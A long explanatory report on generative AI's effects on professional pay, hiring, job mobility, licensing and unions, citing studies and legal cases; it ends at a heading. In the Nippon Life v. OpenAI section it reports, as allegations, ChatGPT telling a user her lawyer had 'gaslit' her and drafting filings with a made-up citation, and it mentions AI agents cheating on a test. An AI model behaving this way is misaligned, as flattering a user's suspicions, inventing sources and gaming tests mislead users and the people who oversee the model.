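Suppose a profession has 10,000 experienced members, and each year 400 leave and 400 beginners finish five years of training. If employers halve their hiring of beginners, the number of experienced members stays at 10,000 for the first five years, then falls by 200 a year, reaching 8,000 after fifteen years. Each employer saves money from the first year, while the later shortage affects the whole industry, so no single firm has much reason to prevent it.

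If clients still need as much expert work by then, the remaining 8,000 can ask for more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found an early pattern consistent with this. Employment of experienced workers has grown faster in occupations that rely more on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and mentoring. This is only a correlation, and it concerns demand for today's experts, not a shortage of new ones.

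Experienced people would benefit from such a shortage only if AI still couldn't do their work. That may not stay true for fifteen years, and AI developers are already paying experts to help train models to make the judgments they make. A mid-career accountant may benefit for a few years from having fewer younger rivals, but a graduate who can't find a first job now won't have the experience to benefit.

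## Have pay and job mobility fallen across white-collar work?

A drop in entry-level hiring may not affect people who already have white-collar jobs, but if they also find it harder to get offers elsewhere, their pay can fall even if they keep their jobs. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) found signs of this in the United States, where pay has dropped in occupations with high AI exposure but employment hasn't. Researchers in Denmark, who could see which workers actually used chatbots, found no effect on pay.

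### Lower pay without fewer jobs

Azar and colleagues studied industries that employ many office workers, such as finance, information and professional services. They took median hourly wages for each occupation and industry from official US statistics for 2018 to 2025. For new hires, they used data up to June 2026 from Revelio, a company that compiles online career profiles and job postings.

The researchers used difference-in-differences, with 2022 as the last year before ChatGPT. In the official data, they compared more and less exposed occupations in the same industry and year. In the Revelio data, they compared occupations within the same firm and year, such as a bank's credit analysts and its security guards, so a shock that hurts the whole bank shouldn't affect the result. They also allowed for changes in each metropolitan area. Because many exposed jobs are easy to do from home, they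 allowed for separate changes after 2022 in jobs that can be done remotely.

These are the estimated differences between an occupation at the 10th percentile of AI exposure and one at the 90th:

| | Latest year | Change relative to 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Median wage of all workers (official data) | 2025 | −4.9% |
| Wages in job postings (Revelio) | 2026 | −8.7% |
| Starting wages (Revelio) | 2026 | −10.8% |
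| Employment (official data) | 2025 | no detectable change |

These percentages are relative to less exposed occupations. If pay rose by 6 percent in a less exposed occupation, a relative fall of 4.9 percent would still leave the more exposed one with a raise of just under 1 percent. The relative fall was larger for new hires than for all workers, as one would expect, because employers can lower an offer more easily than an existing salary.

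The direction of the change is much more certain than its size, which depends heavily on the method. In the official data, Azar and colleagues find an average fall of about 4.6 percent since 2022 when they weight occupations to make the more and less exposed ones resemble each other. Without those weights, the fall over the same gap in exposure is only about 1.3 percent, though still statistically significant. In the Revelio data, counting small and large groups of workers equally cuts the estimate for starting wages by more than half.

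By 2026, starting wages had fallen by 7.5 percent for junior positions and 3.2 percent for mid-level ones. The estimated fall for senior positions was 1.8 percent, which could be due to chance. "Junior" refers to rank here, and the estimated fall was largest among junior staff over 40, so long experience in a junior job such as paralegal doesn't seem to offer protection. Changes in the education, experience and demographics of the people hired explain little of the overall decline.

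*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a report from the investment firm Apollo, also found slower wage growth and no change in employment in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude heavily. But the slowdown was concentrated among the lowest earners, and there was no significant effect on top earners, so the report is weak evidence about well-paid professionals.

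### Fewer moves to other employers

The theory of interchangeable workers predicts lower wages with stable employment, but this pattern could have other causes. Azar and colleagues therefore used the career profiles to check whether people were also less likely to leave their employers.

The share of employees who left in a year fell by 3.0 percentage points between the 10th and 90th percentiles of exposure. Nearly all of this came from a fall in the share who left and started another job within 90 days, which dropped by 2.8 points, or 29 percent of its earlier level. About 97 of every 1,000 employees used to move directly to another job each year, and a fall of that size would reduce that to 69. The number of people who left and stayed out of work did not detectably change.

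Fewer job moves suggest weaker outside options. If competitors stop making offers to an accountant, she has less bargaining power, even if her own job is secure.

She might also stay because she likes her job more than before. So Azar and colleagues estimated how strongly departures respond to pay. An employer that is losing staff may raise wages in response, which would distort a simple comparison of pay and departures. To avoid this, they predicted each firm's wages in one group of occupations from how generously it paid in another.

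In the most exposed fifth of the sample, 1 percent higher pay reduced departures by about 5.2 percent before ChatGPT's release and by 2.9 percent afterward. An employer that pays a little less than its competitors now loses fewer people than it would have before, so its power to set wages has grown.

To estimate the possible effect on pay, Azar and colleagues use the textbook formula for an employer with wage-setting power, in which pay equals output per worker × *ε* ÷ (1 + *ε*). Here *ε* is the response of a firm's labor supply to its pay. They set it at twice the response of departures to pay, because they assume that higher pay attracts recruits as effectively as it retains staff.

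| | Fall in departures when pay is 1% higher | Implied pay per dollar of output |
|---|---|---|
| Least exposed fifth, before ChatGPT | 1.9% | $0.79 |
| Least exposed fifth, after | 1.4% | $0.73 |
| Most exposed fifth, before ChatGPT | 5.2% | $0.91 |
| Most exposed fifth, after | 2.9% | $0.85 |

The formula implies that both groups lost about 6 cents per dollar of output. It therefore can't explain why pay fell further in exposed occupations, even though departures there became much less sensitive to pay. Azar and colleagues present the calculation only as an illustration. It leaves out individual bargaining and the non-financial attractions of a job.

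The more direct evidence, that fewer people are moving, also has several possible explanations. Azar and colleagues acknowledge that firms may want less of the work AI can do, firms may have become choosier, or people may struggle to move into less exposed occupations. All three would weaken workers' outside options, but the first could happen without AI. The decline in departures also began in 2023, when few firms had reorganized work around chatbots. The comparison year, 2022, came at the end of a pandemic hiring boom in technology, when programmers probably had unusually good alternatives.

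### What schooling and experience are worth

If AI makes textbook knowledge less scarce, it should reduce the extra pay that comes with education. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) tested this using January 2018 to June 2026 data from the Current Population Survey, a large US household survey.

Their model separates knowledge that people can write down, which they mostly learn at school, from judgment they acquire through practice. AI adds to the written knowledge. Suppose one tax adviser has 60 units of it and another has 40, so the first has 50 percent more. If AI gives each of them another 100 units, the first has 160 and the second 140, so the first has only 14 percent more. Practical judgment may become more valuable, because people need it to apply the added knowledge. But some experience consists of routines for doing the work the old way, and those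 may lose value.

The study compared the quarter of occupations most exposed to generative AI with the least exposed quarter. Before ChatGPT, each additional year of schooling raised pay in the most exposed occupations by about 7.5 percent. Afterward, that return fell by 0.55 percentage points relative to the least exposed occupations. At the lower return, four extra years of schooling would raise pay by 32 percent instead of 35.

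The return to experience changed in a more complicated way:

| Years since leaving school | Change in what one more year adds to pay |
|---|---|
| 3 | +0.26 percentage points |
| 15 | no significant change |
| 25 | −0.12 percentage points |

The negative figure means that for people with 25 years' experience, another year adds less to their pay than it used to. It doesn't mean they have lost ground to newcomers. Added up over a career, the estimates imply that someone with 18 years' experience has gained almost 3 percent relative to someone just out of school, and someone with 30 years' experience about 1.6 percent. This fits Azar and colleagues' finding that starting wages fell more for junior positions.

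Levy Yeyati and colleagues found no similar change when they repeated the test using the start of the pandemic instead of ChatGPT's release. Their result also holds when the technology sector is excluded. However, years since leaving school are a rough measure of work experience, since they include time spent unemployed or raising children. The wage return to schooling also fell in the first year after ChatGPT's release, which seems early for AI to have changed what degrees are worth.

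### No effect on pay in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, measured whether workers used AI, not just how exposed their occupations were to it. They surveyed Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, legal professionals, journalists and software developers, in late 2023 and again in late 2024. The second survey received about 25,000 responses from 7,000 workplaces. Denmark's statistics office linked the answers to monthly records of pay and hours through December 2024.

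After ChatGPT's release, the earnings of chatbot users changed no differently from those of non-users, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent in either direction. Users earned more than comparable non-users, by about 9 percent if their employers encouraged them to use chatbots and 4 percent if not, but these gaps existed before the release.

Humlum and Vestergaard also found no effect among people who used chatbots every day or said they saved more than an hour a day. None of the 11 occupations showed a significant change, although the estimates for individual occupations are less precise. Total hours of work also did not change at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Early-career employment fell in several exposed occupations in Denmark, but workplaces that encouraged chatbots could account for at most about a quarter of the national decline.

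These results are reassuring about pay cuts but less so about bargaining power. Someone who finishes her work an hour earlier and gets no raise has not captured the gain. Eighty-five percent of users put at least some of the time they saved into other tasks for their employer. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that workers may overestimate how much time they save, or may value easier work enough to accept the same pay. More pleasant work could also help explain why fewer Americans in exposed jobs are leaving.

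By December 2024, Danish workers who used chatbots were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation since ChatGPT's release. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for the users who switched than for other Danish employees. The link between chatbot use and switching was strongest in IT support, which doesn't require a formal qualification, and absent among teachers and accountants, who need years of prior education. AI may have helped people enter new occupations, or people may have started using it because they were new to the job.

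Comparing workers who use AI with those who don't would miss a loss shared by everyone in an occupation. For example, if AI lets outsiders write good advertisements, marketing specialists lose bargaining power even if they never use a chatbot.

Humlum and Vestergaard looked for a shared loss in pay in several ways. The 11 occupations kept a steady share of about 20 percent of all Danish earnings, and 99.5 percent of non-users said that AI had not affected their pay. These checks make a large shared loss unlikely. A small one is harder to rule out, because a 5 percent fall in the occupations' relative pay would reduce their share only from 20 percent to about 19.2 percent.

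An American study also contradicts the claim that pay has fallen. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes the study, in which Jonathan Hartley and colleagues linked survey data on AI use in each occupation to administrative records. They found small positive effects on wages and no decline in employment or job openings in exposed occupations. Because the study measures AI use by occupation, it should detect losses shared by users and non-users. Its results are therefore harder to reconcile with Azar and colleagues' findings than the Danish results are.

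### Did the trouble start before ChatGPT?

Frank and colleagues challenge the assumption that AI caused whatever happened to exposed occupations after November 2022. They used monthly unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate how likely people in each broad occupational group were to be claiming benefits.

People in occupations highly exposed to AI, such as programmers, are usually much less likely to claim unemployment benefits than people in less exposed ones, such as construction workers. That advantage began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. After the release, the risk in exposed occupations leveled off. If AI had caused the earlier rise, the risk should have kept rising as more people adopted the technology.

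Interest rates fit the timing better than ChatGPT's release does. The US central bank began raising them in March 2022, and exposed occupations lost more of their advantage as rates went up. When Frank and colleagues left interest rates out of their statistical model, exposed occupations seemed to have suffered badly after ChatGPT's release, but the apparent effect was no longer significant when they included rates. The researchers also point to the end of the pandemic hiring boom and to a 2022 tax change that made it more expensive to employ software developers.

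Frank and colleagues found a similar pattern among graduates when they examined more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. Before ChatGPT's release, the classes of 2021 and 2022 were already getting a smaller share of the jobs most exposed to AI. They were also getting fewer well-paid jobs generally, which suggests a problem wider than AI.

After the release, graduates whose courses had covered more AI-exposed skills found work slightly faster, and they earned somewhat more if they entered a highly exposed occupation. This is compatible with the falling return to schooling in Levy Yeyati and colleagues' study, because a year of education may add less to pay than it did while a year spent on programming still adds more than a year spent on something unrelated to the job. The course descriptions used to measure graduates' skills came from 2017 or earlier.

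Frank and colleagues' findings are compatible with a fall in pay, because unemployment records don't show when an accountant keeps her job but can't get a raise. In their graduate data, the extra pay associated with entering a more exposed occupation shrank by about 70 percent after ChatGPT's release. But those salaries are Revelio's estimates, so this is not fully independent support for Azar and colleagues.

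In the official wage data, pay in exposed occupations followed no unusual trend before 2022 and fell significantly behind only in 2024. This timing fits an effect of AI, but wages often respond slowly, so it also fits a slump in demand that began in early 2022.

### The missing white-collar jobs

The same uncertainty applies to a widely reported estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it should. The estimate comes from the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. According to Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, RAISE US's partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic.

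*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) estimates the shortfall in white-collar employment by extending its growth from 2005 to 2019 to the present. On that path, there would now be about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, but there are 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Irwin and Brown say the missing workers were never hired, rather than laid off.

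The figure measures how far white-collar employment is below its earlier trend, not how many jobs AI has taken. If employment had grown about two-thirds of a percentage point more slowly than that trend each year since 2019, for any reason, that would produce the whole gap. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic hiring as possible causes.

The estimate is consistent with Azar and colleagues' finding that employment held up in exposed occupations, because they compared occupations within the same industry. A decline across all of a bank's office jobs would largely cancel out in that comparison. Slower hiring across white-collar work, whatever its cause, would leave people with fewer jobs to move to, which could help explain why so many are staying in their current ones.

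### Why do the studies disagree?

Pay in exposed American occupations has probably fallen relative to other occupations since 2022. Two separate data sources show this decline, and pay fell more for new hires, as one would expect if employers had lowered their offers. It is harder to explain why the Danish study and Hartley and colleagues' survey found nothing similar.

The results differ partly because the Danish study compares AI users with non-users in the same occupation. If AI makes a whole occupation's expertise less scarce, that method can't detect the resulting loss, but Azar and colleagues' comparison between occupations can. This doesn't explain Hartley and colleagues' result, however. Measuring actual use also doesn't always make the decline disappear, since Azar and colleagues still found a significant fall in starting wages when they replaced their exposure scores with data on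 how people use Claude.

The Danish records end in December 2024, before the more capable AI agents of 2025 and 2026. But the official American data already showed a fall of 6.7 percent in 2024, so the difference in dates can't be the whole explanation. Danish labor law isn't an obvious explanation either, since Danish employers can hire and dismiss people about as easily as American ones, and most workers in the study negotiate their pay every year. Causes specific to the United States, such as the 2022 tax change, could have lowered American pay without affecting Danish pay.

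The figure for starting wages is less reliable because it uses Revelio's estimates, which fill gaps with information from visa applications, salary websites and surveys. But these estimates can't explain the whole pattern, because wages also fell in job postings and in the official data. Remote work also seems an unlikely explanation, since removing the adjustment for it makes the estimated fall somewhat larger in the official data and slightly smaller in Revelio's.

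Interest rates are harder to rule out. Comparing occupations within a firm accounts for shocks to the whole firm, but higher rates might lead a bank to stop hiring programmers while keeping its security guards. Azar and colleagues therefore also compared workers in the same occupation, whose exposure differs because they do slightly different versions of the job. Starting wages still fell more for those with higher exposure, even after the researchers controlled for every change affecting that occupation within a particular firm or city. This is their best answer to Frank and colleagues, because a general cut in hiring programmers would affect both the more exposed and the less exposed programmers. However, the wages are Revelio's estimates. Revelio uses job titles both to classify jobs and to estimate their pay, so errors in its wage model could correlate with the small differences in exposure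 that the test depends on.

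## Do licenses protect lawyers, doctors and other regulated professions?

Studies of white-collar pay usually mix people who need a license with people who don't. A law firm's attorneys and its marketing staff may both be highly exposed to AI, but only the attorneys benefit from a law that keeps unlicensed competitors out of court. Azar and colleagues, for example, split their results by seniority and age rather than by license, and their sample leaves out health care. Most of the evidence on licenses therefore comes from studies of individual professions.

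How much a license protects its holder depends on what it reserves. It may reserve an act, such as prescribing medicine. It may reserve only a title, such as "certified translator" in Quebec, so that anyone can do the work without using the title. Or it may reserve the right to sign, as when an auditor approves a company's accounts and becomes liable for mistakes in the audit.

Legal protection for the same profession can vary widely by place. In most American states, advising someone on their particular legal problem counts as practicing law. In England and Wales, anyone may charge for most kinds of legal advice, and the law reserves a shorter list of activities, such as conducting litigation.

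License holders can lose bargaining power even when licensing rules are strict. Clients may do the work themselves, license holders with less training may take on more of it, regulators may admit providers that rely on AI, and large clients may pay for fewer hours.

### Clients who represent themselves

In the mid-1800s, many American states let almost anyone practice law. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) recounts that New Hampshire gave this right to every citizen over 21 in 1842, and Indiana gave it to every voter in 1851. Illinois was stricter, and in 1841 its Supreme Court rejected a brief because an unlicensed agent had signed it. Corporations later began to compete with lawyers for work on contracts and paperwork, and in 1917 Illinois banned corporations from providing legal services.

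Rules against the unauthorized practice of law exempt people who represent themselves. A person representing herself may draft her own motion, but a friend without a law license may not draft it for her. A chatbot could count as a tool she uses or as something more like the unlicensed friend.

In a case before a federal court in Chicago, the insurer Nippon Life says that Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024 and wanted to reopen it a year later. Her attorney told her that the release she had signed ruled this out. She allegedly gave their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her. ChatGPT answered that he had, so she fired her attorneys and used it to write more than 60 filings in two lawsuits. The filings included a made-up citation.

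Nippon is suing OpenAI for interfering with the settlement, helping Dela Torre abuse the legal process, and practicing law without a license. It wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI faces US lawsuit alleging ChatGPT practised law without licence*. In May 2026 OpenAI asked the judge to end the case, arguing that Nippon should pursue the people who misuse ChatGPT, but the case was still pending in October. Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) lists both sides' main filings.

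OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a helpful tool that improves access to justice, and also argues that a system that predicts likely words can't have the knowledge or intent needed to interfere with a settlement. Kalish thinks these positions conflict. Nippon replies that a company is responsible for its tools, and cites OpenAI's own account of AI agents that went to great lengths to cheat on a test. The argument about intent matters most for the claims about the settlement and abuse of process. It matters less for unlicensed practice, because a person can practice law without a license while sincerely trying to help.

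The ruling may settle less than lawyers hope, because Nippon relied on an older Illinois law written for unlicensed individuals. The 1917 law on corporations seems a better fit, so if OpenAI wins, another plaintiff could sue under it.

Many people already go to court with AI's help. Kalish cites two studies that found writing flagged as AI-generated in more than 18 percent of filings by people without a lawyer, and the share has risen every year since ChatGPT's release. Lawyers have probably lost much less business than the number of these filings would imply, because many of these people could never have afforded a lawyer. The filings also create work for the other side's lawyers. Dela Torre filed 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements with ChatGPT's help in her first case alone, according to the complaint in ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*.

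Since October 2025, OpenAI's terms have required a licensed professional to be involved when people use its products for tailored legal or medical advice (AI Law Wiki's *Nippon Life v OpenAI Foundation*). This requirement may help the company in court, but it does little to protect lawyers if ChatGPT still answers legal questions.

A New York bill would go further by making companies that run chatbots liable for harm from substantive advice that only a licensed person may give. AGG's *Nationwide Wave Ahead* lists medicine, law, dentistry, psychology and social work among the professions the bill covers. According to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, companies could not avoid liability with a disclaimer, but developers that only license their technology to a chatbot's operator would be exempt. The law firm Dechert notes that users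 could sue for their actual losses, and for legal costs if the violation was willful.

A critic in Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objects that the bill covers far more than chatbots that pose as lawyers, and leaves courts to guess where information ends and professional practice begins. The bill reached the Senate floor in March 2026 but has been with the Senate Rules Committee since June 5, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025). If it passes, New Yorkers could still run an open model on their own computers.

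Self-service is more limited in medicine because patients can ask a chatbot for a diagnosis but can't write their own prescriptions. People may still rely on AI instead of seeing a doctor. A Florida pastor is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). If courts hold AI companies liable for such harm, the companies may restrict medical answers even where no licensing law requires it.

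### Nurses and dental hygienists

A patient who needs a licensed professional may not need the most expensive one. Roughly half of U.S. states already let nurse practitioners work without a physician's supervision, and AI may help them take on harder cases where the law allows it.

Such limits appear to raise prices. *How Occupational Licensing Requirements Affect Access to Middle-Skills Pathways*, by Joslin and McKenna of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors less regulation, reviews the evidence. In one study, limits on what dental hygienists may do were associated with a 12 percent increase in the cost of basic dental care. Another found that tighter restrictions on health professionals raised the price of a child's checkup by 3 to 16 percent without improving care. Some of the extra money may pay for less efficient staffing rather than go to dentists and doctors.

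These studies aren't about AI, but AI could strengthen the hygienists' case. If software helps a hygienist find decay on an X-ray as reliably as a dentist can, dentists will have a harder time arguing that only they should diagnose it.

Licensed professions may still keep their legal protection for years. Joslin and McKenna report that states very rarely remove a licensing requirement and that licensing boards tend to add requirements over time. In Maryland, for example, long-licensed occupations require 6 percent more education than when their licenses began. A hygienist with excellent software gains no bargaining power over a dentist while the law still requires the dentist's approval.

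### Regulators that admit AI providers

In May 2025 the SRA, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorized Garfield.Law, the first firm it had allowed to provide legal services purely through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. Its prices start at £2 for a polite reminder letter, according to the Law Gazette.

The regulator set conditions that keep licensed people involved. Garfield may not propose case law, because language models often invent it. It can take a step only after the client approves it. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance. *AI Law Firm Scores UK Courtroom First* (Borman, 2026) describes Garfield's win in June 2026 as the first courtroom win by an "AI lawyer".

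Garfield may have taken little work from solicitors so far. The winner of a small claim usually can't recover legal fees from the loser, so many businesses would never have paid a solicitor to pursue a £2,000 debt. The firm also lets other law firms use its system, which makes it partly their supplier.

Another authorized firm, LawFairy, assesses immigration cases for £149. Its software follows encoded legal rules and uses generative AI only to support the interface. Rose (2026), in *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm*, describes a Swiss man whose immigration adviser had prepared his application under the wrong visa category. LawFairy identified the right category and connected him with a solicitor, who found further problems and obtained the visa. The solicitor gained a client but may have lost the fee for the first consultation. We can't tell how often either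 happens from LawFairy's account of one case.

More such firms are arriving. Conclusive Legal launched in November 2026 with fixed-price litigation and describes itself as "human first" (Legal Futures, *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval*, 2026). A European firm uses AI agents for most of the preparation and plans to apply next year for an English license as an alternative business structure (ABS), a law firm that people who aren't lawyers may own or help to run (Hilborne, *European AI-first law firm aims to become English ABS*, 2026).

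Most American states forbid non-lawyers from owning law firms, which makes it harder for a technology company to enter the market as one. Utah and Arizona have loosened their rules, and some Canadian provinces let companies test new legal services under supervision. But *Future of law* (Thomas, 2026) found in its April survey that no other jurisdiction had authorized AI-based firms as England had.

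In health care, Illinois and Utah have moved in opposite directions. An Illinois law from August 2025 bars AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may still use AI for administrative work. The law protects them from companies that sell AI therapy, but it is less clear how far it applies to general chatbots, which many people consult about their problems.

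Utah began a trial in January 2026 in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for certain common medicines. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and after that the system can renew without a doctor's approval. The trial relies on a temporary exemption from the usual rules.

Utah's trial challenges doctors' licenses more directly than a chatbot that answers medical questions, because it lets AI renew prescriptions, an act the law reserves for licensed professionals. But renewals are among the easiest parts of a doctor's job. Under Autor and Thompson's framework, losing them would leave doctors with work that requires more expertise on average, and would not necessarily lower their pay. An AI system that could write the first prescription would be a greater threat to doctors.

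### Clients that pay for fewer hours

Large companies still need lawyers to represent them in court, but they can question why they pay for so many. Big American law firms make much of their profit by charging clients more for junior lawyers' time than those juniors cost, which lawyers call leverage. It works best when juniors spend many hours on research and document review, which AI can now shorten.

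Banks have begun to demand a share of what law firms save by using AI. Morgan Stanley plans to put most of its outside legal work up for competitive bidding by the end of 2026, using alternatives to hourly billing such as fixed fees. Citigroup asks firms bidding for its work to explain how much AI saves them, and Goldman Sachs has asked firms to disclose how much time AI saves. Human Resources Director's *AI is threatening to disrupt this profession's pay* (2026) reports these demands, citing a Financial Times article.

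Hourly rates have not fallen, however. The average rate for associates, the junior lawyers at these firms, reached $798 in 2026, up 33 percent since 2023, which implies an earlier rate of about $600. Partners' rates rose by 29 percent. The table shows what this means for a job that took 100 associate hours in 2023:

| | Associate hours | Rate | Client's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | $600 | $60,000 |
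| 2026, no time saved | 100 | $798 | $79,800 |
| 2026, a quarter of the time saved | 75 | $798 | $59,850 |
| 2026, half of the time saved | 50 | $798 | $39,900 |

AI has to save a quarter of the time before the client pays less than in 2023, which may help explain why the banks are complaining now.

Suppose an associate costs the firm $300 an hour (an invented figure). At the 2026 rate, the partners keep $49,800 from a 100-hour job but only $24,900 if AI halves the hours. With a fixed fee of $60,000, the partners would keep $45,000 from the 50-hour job. Fixed fees therefore let a firm profit from working faster, at least until clients learn how little time the work takes. Goldman would get that information from the disclosure it has requested. Freelancers in Bangladesh described the same problem with clients who use AI themselves.

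The demands have not yet transformed the market. Gretta Rusanow, who advises law firms at Citi, told the Financial Times that she did not yet see a formal shift across whole firms. She expects firms to charge fixed fees for routine work and bill by the hour for complex work.

Some partners hope to replace the hours lost to AI with better work. Junior lawyers have traditionally had to move "up or out", earning promotion or leaving the firm. In the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *From up or out to up and out*, Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins argue that as AI automates the work at the bottom of the firm, it pushes the remaining lawyers up, toward difficult judgments, and out, into neighboring fields such as strategy and public policy. A partner might, for example, advise on a merger's legal, financial and political risks together.

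The big accounting firms already compete for that work through the large legal businesses they have built, and some corporate legal departments have cut their costs by more than half with "virtual law firms". A license also protects lawyers less as they move away from legal work, because anyone may sell strategic advice. Roberts and Wilkins acknowledge that people in every disrupted profession may tell themselves they will move "up and out".

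Auditing is the clearest example of how a license can guarantee work without protecting fees. Many companies have to buy an audit, and only licensed auditors may sign it. KPMG, one of the world's largest accounting firms, needs an audit of its own international organization. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that KPMG had pressed its auditor, Grant Thornton UK, to pass on savings from AI and had threatened to replace it. The audit fee fell 14 percent, from $416,000 in 2024 to $357,000 in 2025.

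KPMG could threaten to switch firms because it could hire another licensed auditor. Licensing rules out unlicensed competitors, but clients can still choose among license holders. If AI lets all license holders work faster, licensing doesn't stop them from underbidding one another. One case doesn't show that audit fees are falling generally, but KPMG also sells audits, and its clients can now use the same argument to seek lower fees.

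### Why radiologists are still well paid

Radiologists interpret medical images, a task computers have become very good at. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. In 2025 American radiologists earned an average of $520,000 a year, 48 percent more than in 2015, according to Deena Mousa's 2025 article in the magazine *Works in Progress*. After inflation, the increase was about 9 percent. Training programs offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, and vacancy rates were at an all-time high.

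Licensing helps protect radiologists. Hospitals generally need a physician to take responsibility for interpreting a scan, and insurers may refuse to cover an interpretation made by software alone. But demand matters at least as much. An aging population needs more scans, and faster interpretation makes it practical to order more. Radiologists also consult with other doctors, talk to patients and perform procedures.

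The number of training places limits how quickly the supply of radiologists can grow when demand rises, which benefits those who already have a license. Commercial lawyers have less of this protection because the United States has no comparable shortage of law graduates. The radiologists' figures come from a period when most imaging software looked for one condition at a time. They show that pay can rise for years in a profession with high AI exposure, but they aren't evidence of what will happen if a system can interpret any scan.

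### What is a signature worth?

Many lawyers think liability and trust will keep licensed people in their jobs. In October 2026 the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, warned its members that they remain accountable when they use AI (Law360's *Lawyers Can't Shift Blame For AI Errors, Law Society Warns*). Daniel Lundqvist, a Swedish lawyer whom Thomas interviewed, says legal practice also depends on reassurance and client relationships, which are hard to automate. Garfield's authorization supports the argument about liability, since even a firm built on AI had to name solicitors who would answer for it.

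But liability alone may not support high fees. Suppose that an error loses a client a £10,000 claim once in 500 cases. The expected loss is £20 per case, and an insurer could cover it for slightly more. If an error in a £1 billion merger costs a tenth of the price and happens once in 1,000 deals, the expected loss is £100,000 per deal. A professional can therefore charge a great deal for taking responsibility for the merger, but not for signing routine debt claims. Insurers may insist on a human check in both cases while they have little data on AI errors.

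That check also has to improve the work. Philip Young, Garfield's co-founder, says lawyers rarely need to change what the system produces, and he thinks human review may soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit". He sells the system, so he has an interest in saying this, but the experiments in which consultants and physicians trusted wrong AI answers give his view some support. If reviewers approve nearly everything, clients may want the signature only because the law requires it.

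Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, argues that AI undermines the purpose of a license. Licensing bodies certify that a person has good judgment, which used to be scarce. AI now produces competent-looking judgments at almost no cost. The law still requires a licensed physician to prescribe, but the diagnosis may have come from a model, and the patient can't tell from the license whether the physician could have reached it alone. Lovén predicts that prices will stay high because license holders remain few, while the cost of the work collapses. He expects the resulting profits to be politically unstable.

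The rise in law firms' rates fits the first part of this prediction, but the argument overlooks how AI changes the supply of licensed work. Licensing limits the number of lawyers, but AI increases the number of contracts each can approve. Suppose a city has 100 contract lawyers who each work 1,600 hours a year. If a contract takes eight hours, they can handle 20,000. If AI reduces that to two hours, they can handle 80,000. Unless clients want four times as many contracts, the lawyers will have to compete for them, and prices will fall even though the number of licensed lawyers hasn't changed. KPMG's audit fee is a small example of this.

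Lovén is more convincing on what could replace today's licenses. AI makes plausible answers easy to get, but they are still hard to check, and people still need a reason to accept them. He suggests narrower credentials for particular ways of working with AI, much as pilots need a separate qualification for certain aircraft. Another option is to make license holders strictly liable for any AI output they sign, so they would have to pay for its errors even if they had been careful.

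Under both these proposals and the view that liability keeps humans in place, somebody answers for the work. The important disagreement for bargaining power is over how many such people a profession needs and how much they have to know. If one solicitor can safely answer for a thousand debt claims a week, she may earn a lot, but most of her former colleagues will need other work.

### Licensed and unlicensed work with the same exposure

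No published study seems to have compared licensed and unlicensed occupations that are equally exposed to AI, which would be the most useful test. The closest evidence is about other shocks. Blair and Chung found that unemployment rose less among licensed workers in two recessions, but a recession reduces demand for work that people still have to do, whereas AI may do the work itself.

Research cited by the R Street Institute found that industrial robots made it harder for workers to move up the income ladder. Looser licensing rules offset more than 90 percent of that harm, probably because people who lost factory jobs could enter other occupations more easily. Licenses might therefore protect an accountant from AI while keeping a displaced translator from becoming an accountant. However, the institute uses the research to argue for deregulation, and the workers robots replaced were quite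 different from those language models affect.

Researchers may be able to test properly whether licenses protect professionals by studying occupations that only some states license. Interior designers need a license in only a handful of states, according to Joslin and McKenna, but their clients can use image generators in every state. If designers' pay has held up better in the states that require a license since 2022, the license probably helped. Every state licenses lawyers and doctors, so for them researchers could compare states that reserve different tasks. For instance, they could track doctors' incomes in Utah if the state's AI system continues to renew prescriptions.

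## Can unions, contracts and proof of human work preserve bargaining power?

Screenwriters don't need a license, so Hollywood's writers have had to rely on a contract to protect themselves from AI. Their union's collective agreement acts as a form of occupational closure without restricting who can become a writer, because studios that have signed it can't pay a writer less than the agreed minimum.

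AI gives employers a cheap new alternative to professionals' work, and unions have tried to restrict its use. They have negotiated limits on AI drafts, minimum pay for revising them, notice of new tools, minimum staffing, and a requirement that studios get an actor's consent before copying the actor's face or voice.

### The writers' agreement of 2023

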